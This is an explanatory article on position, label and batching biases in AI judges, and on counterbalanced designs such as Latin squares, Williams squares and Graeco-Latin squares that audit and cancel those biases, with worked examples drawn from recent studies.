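Running the second order sometimes adds very little. *Joint Consistency* (2026), a method that uses pairwise verdicts to choose among sampled solutions, reached 97.1% accuracy with both orders and 96.8% with one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 AI judges it tested, but did find it in every typed decision model, a cheaper kind of judge. Correcting for a bias that isn't there can also make results worse. In a simulation with an unbiased judge in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a model with bias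 terms recovered 79% of the top items, while a plain Bradley–Terry model recovered 86%.

### What SAGE's inconsistency rates measure

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test built around the swap. It needs no human labels because it checks only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees every pair in both orders and may call a tie. A pair is inconsistent unless the second verdict is the exact reverse of the first, so a win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a failure. A full run takes 19,500 judgments, which Feng and colleagues put at under $7 and an hour with a cheap model. Doubling the calls is therefore rarely a serious obstacle for an audit.

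On a sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2%, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The full test comes in two versions. In the easy one, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and in the hard one Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. All 13 general-purpose judges did worse on the hard version:

| Judge | Inconsistent, easy | Inconsistent, hard |
|---|---|---|
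| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

This is better evidence about close answers than the U-shaped curve from MT-Bench, because Feng and colleagues varied the source of the answers rather than inferring closeness from the judge's own verdicts. It also supports the earlier suspicion that comparisons between different models are too optimistic a guide to reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. A constant bias could again explain the rise, since a judge that always returns its likelier verdict flips exactly when |b| > |q|.

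Feng and colleagues label the rates from their sample "positional bias", but they acknowledge that the full test's measure also picks up the judge's randomness. A judge with no position effect that tossed a coin for every verdict would be inconsistent on half the pairs. Allowing ties changes that rate, as *mimeo* (2026) notes: a judge that returned 40% wins, 40% losses and 20% ties at random would agree with itself on only 36% of pairs, while one that always called a tie would agree with itself on all of them. SAGE's scores barely changed over ten repeated runs, but this doesn't rule out randomness, because a coin-tossing judge's average over 9,750 pairs would be nearly as steady. Separating randomness from position effects requires repeated runs in the same order, or a count of which slot the judge favours when swapping the order changes its verdict.

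### When a locked model looks neutral

As the bias grows, the average of the two orders approaches 50% whatever the judge prefers. With q still at 0.5 and b at 6, the average is 50.1%. The extreme case is position lock, in which a model returns the same slot or letter in both orders, regardless of content.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied position lock in tests of models' values. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as confidentiality against care, and had nine models choose "A" or "B". Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, and each option carried each letter in 20 of them. Tests of this kind often report how firmly a model commits to its choices, and Won and colleagues used an extremity index for this:

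extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of draws in which the model chose a designated option. A model that always makes the same choice on each dilemma scores 1, and one that splits evenly on every dilemma scores 0.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 draws. Each option was labelled "B" in half of them, so P was exactly 0.50. A model that had weighed the options and found them equal would also have a P near 0.50. That neutral model would have q and b both near zero, whereas the model locked on "B" has a huge b and an unknown q. Won and colleagues use the letters chosen to distinguish the two cases, counting a dilemma as locked if the model's majority letter is the same under both arrangements.

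The models with the lowest extremity were locked on the most dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an extremity of 0.06 and was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 had 0.34 and was locked on 11, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.48 and was locked on 9. GPT-5.5 had 0.95 and was locked on none. Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the locked share was −0.986, but Won and colleagues warn against treating this as a discovery. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so extremity can hardly exceed one minus the locked share, and a strong negative correlation follows from the definitions. How firmly a model chose on its other dilemmas is more informative. Opus scored 0.62 on its remaining seven and Sonnet 0.87 on its remaining nine, so neither was neutral where it responded to the content.

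Some apparent locks are due to chance. A model that picks "A" or "B" at random with equal probability has a 41.2% chance of a majority for "A" in 20 draws, the same for "B", and a 17.6% chance of an even split. The probability that both arrangements give the same majority letter is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 is far above this chance level and Opus's 11 is moderately above it, but Sonnet's 9 could be luck, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided. They suggest that more draws would sharpen the test, but under this majority rule more draws would raise the chance level toward one half, because even splits become rarer. Their other suggestion, to test how lopsided the letters are on each dilemma, is better because random picks would almost never give "B" 40 times out of 40.

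### The same model through another client

Won and colleagues then remeasured the three most locked models under other access configurations (the software that sends the prompt and whether the model may reason before it answers). They began with the original clients, which were Anthropic's command-line tool for the Claude models and a client with a tight output limit for DeepSeek.

| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
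|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5 | locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | extremity | 0.06 | none | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | locked share | 1.00 | none | 0.22 |

DeepSeek returned empty replies through the direct API without a reasoning budget. An auditor who used only the original clients would have called DeepSeek neutral on nearly everything, but the same model made fairly firm choices under another configuration. Won and colleagues claim only that the low readings were not evidence of neutrality, not that the last column shows the models' true values.

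The cause of this effect is less clear. For the Claude models, most of the rise in extremity came from changing the client, with reasoning off both before and after. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 17.6% of the prompts. In a separate test with English prompts, the later Claude Opus 5 was locked on at most one dilemma at every effort setting, including two settings at which it never reasoned. Reasoning may help, but a model can evidently respond to the content without it.

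### Which of this applies to judges?

A 50% win rate averaged over both orders can mean that two answers are equally good, that the judge can't distinguish them, or that its verdicts don't depend on the answers at all. Liu and colleagues found an example of the last case in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs. Even after they modelled its position effect, its estimated sensitivity on held-out questions was still zero. When b is that large, the verdicts contain almost no information about q.

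On a benchmark with known answers, a judge locked to one slot scores 50% and looks incompetent, which is roughly the correct conclusion. The danger is greater where nobody knows the right answer, as on a leaderboard or in preference data for training, because there 50% looks like evidence that two models are equally good. Auditors can detect the problem without extra runs by counting how often the judge picks the same slot twice, as long as they remember that a judge choosing at random does so on half of all pairs when each order is run once.

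The locked shares should not be assumed to hold for AI judges in general. Won and colleagues asked questions, mostly in Korean, that were designed to be evenly balanced, and requested only a letter in reply. Many judges instead write out their reasons and compare answers that differ in quality.

Their warning about configuration does have a parallel in judging. Some evaluation software saves time by reading a judge's verdict from the probabilities for the first token (word or word fragment) of its answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) examined 924 pairs on which judges would not have started with a verdict. Verdicts forced from the first token flipped with the order on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write out its answer. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed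 the problem in those seven.

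## How do Latin squares and other counterbalanced designs work?

In a Latin square design, a judge sees k items in k different orders, with each item taking each position once. In a Williams square, each item also directly follows every other item equally often. These designs need k or 2k calls, while running every order of ten items would take 3,628,800. They guarantee balance only in position and, for the Williams square, in immediate neighbours.

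Swapping a pair of answers covers both possible orders. The larger designs are for longer lists, such as several answers that a judge ranks in one prompt or a menu of options that a model chooses from.

### Plans for a list

Using one fixed order requires the fewest calls. Repeating it measures run-to-run noise, but an item that always comes first keeps any advantage of the first slot. An auditor can instead run all k! orders of k items. Every item then appears in every slot equally often and directly follows every other item equally often, but the number of calls rises from 24 for four items to 120 for five and 720 for six.

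An auditor can use any number of random orders. They balance everything on average, but the balance is poor in a small sample. Four random orders of four items have only a 1 in 576 chance of forming a Latin square. Suppose the first slot adds one point to a score and the four items are equally good. This position effect alone gives the gap between two items' average scores a standard deviation of 0.35 points after four random orders and 0.07 after 100, compared with zero after the four orders of a Latin square.

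The design most similar to the swap runs the list in one order and in reverse. Each item's average position is the middle of the list, so averaging the two runs cancels a steady rise or fall in scores down the list. It doesn't remove a preference for both ends, because the first and last items only trade places.

Cyclic rotation moves the first item to the end and repeats until every item has led the list. Four items give the orders 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 1, 3 4 1 2 and 4 1 2 3. These orders form the simplest Latin square, but there are 576 Latin squares for four items, and they differ in which items are adjacent.

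| Plan | Calls for 4, 5 and 10 items | Each item in each slot | Each item after each other item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1, 1, 1 | no | no |
| An order and its reverse | 2, 2, 2 | average position only | no |
| Random orders | any number | on average | on average |
| Cyclic rotation | 4, 5, 10 | exactly | no |
| Other Latin squares | 4, 5, 10 | exactly | depends on the square |
| Williams square | 4, 10, 10 | exactly | exactly |
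| All orders | 24; 120; 3,628,800 | exactly | exactly |

Every call contains the whole list, so judging ten answers in ten orders takes 10 calls, and the judge reads 100 answers in total. Comparing all pairs in both orders would take 90 calls and 180 answers.

### Why rotation cancels position offsets

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested how language models update their beliefs as evidence arrives. They asked multiple-choice questions, such as which of five star ratings a user would give a film, and read the model's probability for each answer letter. To remove position bias, they rotated the options, which took 5 calls per question instead of the 120 needed to test every order.

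To prove that this works, they assume that slot s adds a fixed offset δₛ to the probability of whichever outcome is in it. If the model would give outcome i probability pᵢ without any slot influence, it gives that outcome probability pᵢ + δₛ in slot s.

1. The k probabilities in any one call sum to 1, and so do the pᵢ. The offsets must therefore sum to 0.
2. Over the k rotations, outcome i visits each slot once, so its average is pᵢ + (δ₁ + … + δₖ)/k, which equals pᵢ.

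The argument requires only that each outcome appear in each slot once, so it holds for every Latin square. It also holds for scores, except that offsets to a score need not sum to zero. They shift every item's average by the same amount, so the differences between items stay the same.

The same calls also measure the bias. Averaged over the rotations, the model gives slot s a probability of 1/k + δₛ, so subtracting 1/k gives the offset δₛ. Without the offset, a model that always picks the same position looks undecided after rotation, just as it does after a swap. If a model always picks the first of five options, rotation gives each outcome 20%, but the first slot's offset is 80 percentage points.

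The assumption that offsets add to probabilities can't always hold, because an outcome with a probability of 2% can't lose five points. If a slot instead multiplies the odds, as on the logit scale, the plain average is slightly wrong. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first slot multiplies an outcome's weight by four before the model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The 60% outcome then gets 86%, 32% and 46% in the three rotations. The averages for the three outcomes are 54%, 32% and 13%, so the ranking is right but the margin is too small, as with an averaged swap. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescaling returns exactly 60%, 30% and 10%.

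*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used a test that avoids this assumption. It hid the questions of a Ukrainian law exam, showed models only the four options, and moved the correct option through all four slots while keeping the others in the same relative order. Moving one item is enough when only that item matters. If a model ignores the options' content, its accuracy with the correct option in a given slot is the rate at which it picks that slot, so its four accuracies sum to 1 however strongly it prefers some slots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a severe slot preference. It was right 12.2% of the time with the correct option first and 65.0% with it last. But its four accuracies summed to 1.43, so it was also using some of the options' content. Amazon's Nova Pro reached 1.09, which the paper could not distinguish from chance.

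### Rotation leaves neighbours together

In the rotation of four items above, item 2 directly follows item 1 in three of the four orders and comes first in the other. The pairs 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 also occur three times each, but the other eight of the 12 possible ordered neighbour pairs never occur. For k items, rotation uses only k of the k(k − 1) pairs. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator*, a web tool for planning experiments, warns that such repeated sequences could cause a carryover effect.

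Suppose a judge rates four answers in one prompt, and answer 1 is so good that whichever answer comes directly after it loses one point by comparison. Under rotation, answer 2 directly follows answer 1 in three of the four orders, so it loses an average of 0.75 points, while answers 3 and 4 lose nothing. If answers 2, 3 and 4 are equally good, the judge will still rank answer 2 last, and repeating the same four orders will only make the auditor more confident in that ranking.

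The data from a rotation can hardly reveal the problem. Answer 1 comes just before answer 2 in every order except the one where answer 2 is first, so any difference in how answer 2 is judged in that order could also be due to its position.

### Building a Williams square

Williams solved this problem in 1949 for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same material. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/CounterBalancing*, a page from a brain sciences unit in Cambridge, gives a recipe. Write down the rotations, then rearrange the columns of that table in the order 1, 2, k, 3, k − 1, 4 and so on, alternating between the low and the high end. For four items this means taking columns 1, 2, 4 and 3:

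| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Neighbour pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1–2, 2–4, 4–3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2–3, 3–1, 1–4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3–4, 4–2, 2–1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4–1, 1–3, 3–2 |

The last column contains all 12 ordered pairs once each. If the four numbers are placed in a circle, so that 1 comes after 4, the first order moves forward one step from 1 to 2, two steps from 2 to 4, and three steps from 4 to 3. Each possible step size therefore occurs once. Every later row adds 1 to each number, which keeps the step sizes but changes where they start. Across the four rows, each step size starts from each number once.

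With an odd number of items the zigzag repeats some steps and misses others. For five items the first order is 1 2 5 3 4, with steps of one, three, three and one. Steps of two and four never occur, but they are what the same order produces when read backwards. The solution is to add the mirror image of every order, which gives 2k orders in which each ordered pair occurs twice. Five items therefore need ten calls, the same as ten items. James Bradley gave a method and proof for balancing neighbours in a 1958 paper, *Complete Counterbalancing of Immediate Sequential Effects in a Latin Square Design*, and the Waterloo generator follows it. (Mathematicians later found single squares for some odd numbers, such as nine, but none exists for three, five or seven.)

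The even squares contain the reverse of every order. In the table, the third order is the first reversed, and the fourth is the second reversed. Each item therefore comes somewhere before each other item in exactly half the orders. Under rotation, item 1 comes before item 2 in three of four orders and before item 4 in only one. For an AI judge, this balance may matter as much as balancing neighbours, because its output can depend on everything earlier in the prompt, not just the previous item.

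Balance is incomplete for items that are further apart. In the four-item square, item 1 is never exactly two places before or after item 3, and the same is true of items 2 and 4. Williams also described larger plans that balance the effects of any number of preceding items, provided those effects are additive. These plans need k(k − 1) orders for k items, so 12 for four items and 20 for five. They work only when k is a prime or a power of a prime, which rules out six and ten.

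### What balance leaves for the analysis

A Williams square does not cancel carryover completely. In the example with the brilliant answer, answers 2, 3 and 4 now lose 0.25 points each on average, so the ranking among those three is fair. Answer 1 loses nothing, because it can't follow itself, which gives it an unfair advantage of 0.25 points over the others. Running all 24 orders would leave the same advantage. In general, if item i adds cᵢ to the score of whatever follows it, item i's average is off by −cᵢ/k relative to the others.

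To remove this, the analyst has to estimate the carryover and subtract it, as Williams intended. Analysts usually do this with a regression that has terms for the item, the slot, the preceding item and the prompt. One square of four items gives 16 scores, and the regression uses up 13 of them, leaving only three to estimate the noise. The audit therefore needs many repeats, for instance by having the same four chatbots answer many questions. A single square also can't isolate an interaction between order and content.

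The auditor still has to decide which answer becomes item 1. If chatbot X is item 1 on every question, any imbalance left by the square always affects the same chatbots. To address this, *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) stacks copies of a Williams square and randomly reassigns items to numbers for each copy. For clinical trials, *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials* (Wang, Wang and Gong) randomises both the construction of the square and the assignment of its sequences to patients.

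For four items, the 24 possible ways to number them produce only six different sets of orders, and each of the 24 orders belongs to exactly one set. If the numbering is random, every order is therefore equally likely to appear, and the average from the square is an unbiased estimate of the average over all 24 orders. This holds even if the order effects are more complicated than fixed offsets and carryover from one neighbour.

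A rotation with random numbering also has this property, as do plain random orders, so the plans differ only in how much noise they leave in the estimate. How much a Williams square gains over random orders in practice is an empirical question, covered in the next section, but it needs no more orders than a rotation when the number of items is even. An R package by Sailer constructs Williams designs and checks whether a plan balances carryover.

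The same designs can also be used to schedule the calls. Separate calls share no context, but a provider may change something on its servers halfway through an audit. If every call that shows answer A first runs on Monday and every call that shows B first runs on Tuesday, such a change would look like an effect of answer order. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) acknowledges that drift could have affected its first study, which ran calls on a fixed schedule. Its replication arranged the calls in blocks that balanced both when each kind of call ran and which kind came just before it.

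### Separating labels from positions

If a prompt always labels its items A, B, C and D from top to bottom, all of these designs move the letter together with the slot. Samanta and colleagues' offsets, for example, reflect the combined effect of being first and being called A. Recent tests of position bias often have this limitation. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the correct option from A to D while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) does much the same, and states that its approach can't separate position bias from letter bias.

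For a pair of answers, the four prompts in the first section are enough. On the logit scale, let L with two subscripts be the log-odds that the judge picks a given answer, so that L₁ₐ is for the answer in the first slot under the name "A" and L₂ᵦ for the second slot and "B". Then

slot effect = (L₁ₐ + L₁ᵦ − L₂ₐ − L₂ᵦ) / 4

label effect = (L₁ₐ + L₂ₐ − L₁ᵦ − L₂ᵦ) / 4

and the average of all four is the judge's preference. The earlier example had the dress-code answer winning 80%, 70%, 50% and 40% of the time. Those figures give a slot effect of 0.66 logits, a label effect of 0.24 and a preference of 0.46.

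Researchers have disagreed about whether position or label matters more ever since they first separated the two. In 2024 Chujie Zheng and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MT-Bench, studied how language models choose among multiple-choice options. They moved the option letters across positions and, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found that the models were more biased toward particular letters than toward particular positions.

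*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reached the opposite conclusion with newer models, that the bias comes mainly from position and only secondarily from the labels. It replaced the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters and then with the digits 1 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time under the three sets of labels, and Nova Pro's rate stayed between 14.7% and 18.2%.

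That conclusion seems too strong. The first option had the first label in all three sets, so a preference against the first label would produce the same results as a preference against the first slot. Sonnet also picked the last option at quite different rates, 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. A decisive test would label the last option "A" and see which way the choices moved.

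Brucks and Toubia came closer to that in *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*. They ran five large experiments on similarity judgments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, combining every level of order, label, framing and justification. They found an order bias and a label bias, both of which depended on how the prompt framed the question and whether it asked for a justification. This suggests that neither bias may be larger in general. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) used a smaller design of the same kind, crossing two orders of a pair of questions with two ways of assigning the letters A and B to the answers.

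### Labels on longer lists

With three or more items, combining every order with every labelling soon becomes too expensive. Four items have 24 orders and 24 labellings, which makes 576 prompts. A Graeco-Latin square does the essential part in k prompts. It consists of two Latin squares, one for items and one for labels, such that every item meets every label exactly once when the two are laid over each other. Mathematicians call such squares orthogonal. Here is one for three answers:

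| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer 1, "A" | answer 2, "C" | answer 3, "B" |
| 2 | answer 2, "B" | answer 3, "A" | answer 1, "C" |
| 3 | answer 3, "C" | answer 1, "B" | answer 2, "A" |

In a Latin square, each answer appears once in each slot and once under each label, and each label appears once in each slot. If the slot and label effects simply add, they cancel out when the auditor compares the answers, and the auditor can estimate each effect separately.

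No such square exists for two items or for six. With two items, the auditor needs all four prompts. Leonhard Euler suspected in 1782 that there were also none for 10, 14, 18 and so on, but by 1960 mathematicians had shown that the squares exist for every size except two and six.

An auditor can't add labels to a standard Williams square with an even number of items. Each label would have to mark k cells, where k is the number of items, and those cells would have to cover each row, slot and item once. If the rows and items are numbered from 0 to k − 1, and each slot takes the number of its item in row 0, then the item in any cell is the row number plus the slot number, minus k if the total is k or more. In the marked cells, the item numbers add up to S, the sum of the numbers from 0 to k − 1, and the row and slot numbers together add up to 2S. These totals can differ only by a multiple of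 k, so S must be a multiple of k. But S is k(k − 1)/2, which is not a multiple of k when k is even. For four items, S is 6, which is not a multiple of 4.

The auditor can instead run the whole Williams square k times, shifting the labels by one place each time. Every item then appears in every slot under every label exactly once. This takes k² prompts, or 16 for four items and 100 for ten. Drawing the labels at random for each call takes fewer prompts and balances them on average, which is probably good enough when the audit covers hundreds of questions.

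The label problem may be avoidable. *ABCD* (2026) gave all the options the same label, had the model write out its chosen answer in full, and matched that text to the options, which produced more stable results than using different labels. This suits short options better than a judge's task, where the model would have to repeat a page of text to name the winner. Removing the labels can reduce accuracy, because scoring then relies on how likely the model finds each answer's text. *GYROval* reports losses of 2.1 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 7.0 on CSQA, a common-sense test. Another method, PriDe, estimates the model's label bias from 5% of the data and corrects the rest, which *SCOPE* (2025) says takes much less computation than running all orders.

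Score scales raise the same problem, since a judge may favor "5" because of the number itself or because it is the last option listed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) separates the two effects by placing each score value in each position equally often.

### Sixteen models and a menu of ten therapies

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) uses a Williams square of order ten in a study of how much variety a panel of language models offers. Sixteen models read 15 invented psychotherapy cases and wrote an interpretation of each. The prompt listed ten therapeutic frameworks, such as cognitive-behavioural and psychodynamic, and asked the model to choose the most informative one or a combination. The models were writing, not judging, but the order of the frameworks could influence their choice, just as the order of answers could influence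 a judge's.

The square supplied ten orders of the menu, and every model received the same ten. Each model received each order three times per case, which makes 30 runs per case, 450 per model and 7,200 planned texts in all. Using one fixed order would also have given every model the same menus, but the results might then have depended on which therapy came first.

The main finding was that the 16 models produced as much variety as 1.69 fully distinct texts, compared with 1.43 for 16 texts by a single model on the same case. The single model's texts came from different menu orders, while the 16 models' texts in each run shared one order. Any order effect therefore adds variety only to the single model's figure, so the true gap is probably larger than 0.26. A fair comparison would need 16 texts by one model under one order, but the study has three. An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose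 in the same way between testing more orders and repeating each order more times.

Vega-Barbas and colleagues never estimated the order effect. About a third of the variation in how much a model's text differed from the others remained unexplained, and they say menu order could be part of it. They recorded which framework each model chose, so they could have checked for an order effect by counting how often each model chose from each slot. Each framework appeared in each slot equally often, so a model that ignored the order would choose from each slot in about 45 of its 450 runs, whichever framework it preferred. A model that chose from the first slot 90 times would have a clear position effect.

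They also used the same square for all three repeats, which shows how much a model's output varies when the order stays the same. But three squares with different random numbering would have covered 30 orders instead of ten and reduced the risk that a chance feature of one square affected the result.

A counterbalanced design also stays balanced only if every call succeeds. Forty calls returned no text, and a filter removed another 78 texts that were broken or in the wrong language, leaving 7,082. Most models lost few or none, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 49 of its 450, so its frameworks no longer appeared in each slot the same number of times. Simple averages over an incomplete square don't cancel position effects exactly. An auditor can rerun the failed calls with the same order or fit a regression that allows for the gaps.

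## What changes when a judge rates many items in one prompt?

When a judge rates many items in one prompt, its verdict on each item can depend on the other items, their order and the verdicts it has already written. Averaging over random orders is usually good enough to find the best item. But it can give a badly wrong answer about which of two groups of items is better, even when the orders are balanced.

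### Why items in one prompt are not independent

Developers put many items in one prompt mainly to save money, since each separate call repeats the instructions. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets with expert labels. Batches of 25 to 100 tweets cut token costs by over 80%, and six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy.

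But, as with answer order, accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. If a judge gets 20% of its yes/no verdicts wrong in each of two arrangements of the items, between 0% and 40% of its verdicts may have changed. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once and didn't count changed verdicts.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how often decisions change when the same items are batched differently. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 online comments for harm and 2,000 student answers for correctness, in batches of 25. Sorting the items into new random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions, while renaming the items' identifiers or rewording the instructions changed 4–8%. AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores separate positive from negative items, still stayed within about 0.03 of its value for items judged alone. In four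 models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6–15% of decisions. When the five smaller models did the easier task of deciding whether a review was worth four stars or more, new batches changed only 3–4% of their decisions.

A judge that rates 25 items in one prompt gives its twelfth verdict with all 25 items and its first eleven verdicts in context. To separate these influences, Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before a verdict and edited the context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring items' texts changed 9–26%. Reordering the neighbouring items changed 4.0% of decisions for items in the first slot, which have no earlier verdicts, compared with 10–12% in the other slots tested.

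Judging each batch in nine orders and taking a majority vote still left 52–60% of the changes in decisions between batches. Voting can't remove the effect of which items share a batch, because reordering a batch doesn't change its items. Small influences can also flip many close decisions. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if half the items pass, a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variation in underlying scores flips 4.5% of the decisions.

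A summary score can improve even when batching makes more verdicts wrong than it corrects. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) had two models screen studies for five literature reviews, singly and in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, it raised Llama's F2 score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it made 85 correct decisions wrong and corrected only 29.

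### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, the statisticians Tianxi Li and Jie Ding modeled how verdicts within a batch depend on each other. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals. Every prompt contained all 30 proposals, and each judge received them in the same 200 random orders, which gave 6,000 verdicts per judge.

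Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. Some of this gap would exist even without carryover, because each proposal appears once per batch, so an acceptance leaves fewer proposals that the judge is likely to accept. With 30 proposals per batch, this effect can explain at most 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, so this effect can't explain all of it.

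Li and Ding model the chance of acceptance on the logit scale:

logit of P(accept) = θ + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + β₃y₃ + γf + u

- θ is the quality of the item, as this judge sees it.
- y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the verdicts one, two and three places earlier, with 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection or an empty place. Each β is the effect of an acceptance at that distance.
- f is 1 for the first item in the batch and 0 otherwise, so γ is the first-slot effect.
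- u is the severity of the batch, a random amount that shifts every verdict in it.

For Gemini, only the previous verdict mattered enough to keep in the statistical model. Its coefficient, β₁, was −0.53, so an acceptance cut the odds of accepting the next item by about 41%. A proposal with a 73% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 61% chance after an acceptance in the same batch. The raw gap in acceptance rates is half as large, partly because the previous verdict hardly changes the chances of proposals whose outcome is nearly certain, and partly because lenient batches produce runs of acceptances, which hide some of the carryover.

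For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of the previous verdict (β₁) was −1.06, and the two verdicts before that had smaller negative effects. Its first-slot effect was +1.88. With six equally good items, the fitted model predicts that Haiku would accept the first 91% of the time and the second 42%. Gemini would accept the first 66% of the time and the rest about 69%. GPT-5.4-mini's severity varied the most from batch to batch. In a batch judged one standard deviation more leniently than average, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance would have a 75% chance.

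To test the models, Li and Ding froze them and collected 100 new batches per judge. They simulated 500 datasets from each model and compared them with the new verdicts on 12 quantities, such as how often an acceptance came two places after a rejection. Of the 36 observed values, 34 fell inside the models' 95% prediction intervals, about as many as expected if the models were correct. The intervals were only 1 to 6 points wide, so the test was meaningful, although many of the 36 values are closely related.

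The check can't show whether the neighbours' texts matter. Every batch held the same 30 proposals, and the equation has no term for the quality of the previous item. A strong proposal is usually accepted, so β₁ combines the effect of its text with the effect of its verdict.

### Why carryover can go either way

The decisions recorded on past cases and the facts of those cases can shift a judge's decision in opposite directions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to decide 65 borderline refund requests and similar claims, each shown with three past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 41.7 points. They then removed the recorded decisions and varied only the facts of the past cases. Approval of the new request was 26.2 points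 lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside them.

Those past cases were near-copies of the request. When Yao and colleagues used cases modelled on a different request, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, but the effect of the facts was still 22 points in the opposite direction. The proposals in a batch also differ from each other, so the contrast between texts may outweigh the influence of earlier verdicts. That would explain the negative carryover Li and Ding found in all three of their judges, though they didn't test this explanation.

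Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models a conversation in which 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same, either "yes" or "no". The next verdict shifted by about five points on average, and by about twice as much on items where the model had been unsure. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The direction of the shift is unclear, because the paper describes a pull toward the prevailing answer, but the negative average it reports would be a shift away from that answer by its own formula.

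### Picking the best item

The usual way to find the best item in a batch is to run many random orders and pick the item with the highest acceptance rate. Li and Ding prove that, when only the previous verdict matters, this finds the best item given enough batches, provided it is far enough ahead of the runner-up. With k items, it is enough that the gap between their average chances of acceptance exceeds

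|β₁| / (k × (1 − tanh(|β₁|/4))²).

For 30 items, the fitted values of β₁ give a required gap of 2.3 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude. The gap is required because no item can follow itself. When carryover is negative, never following itself should help the best item, as in the earlier example of the brilliant answer, so these thresholds are probably stricter than necessary.

A Williams square can reduce the noise in the acceptance rates. Li and Ding simulated batches of six items, one of them better than the rest, using the fitted values for Claude and Gemini. Each figure below is the percentage of 10,000 simulations that picked the best item. They made the best item's advantage in quality smaller as the number of batches grew, to keep the task about equally hard.

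| Simulated judge | Batches | Random orders, averaged | Williams squares, averaged | Random orders, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 | 46.7 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| Claude | 12 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 51.3 |
| Claude | 18 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini | 6 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| Gemini | 12 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| Gemini | 18 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 49.8 |

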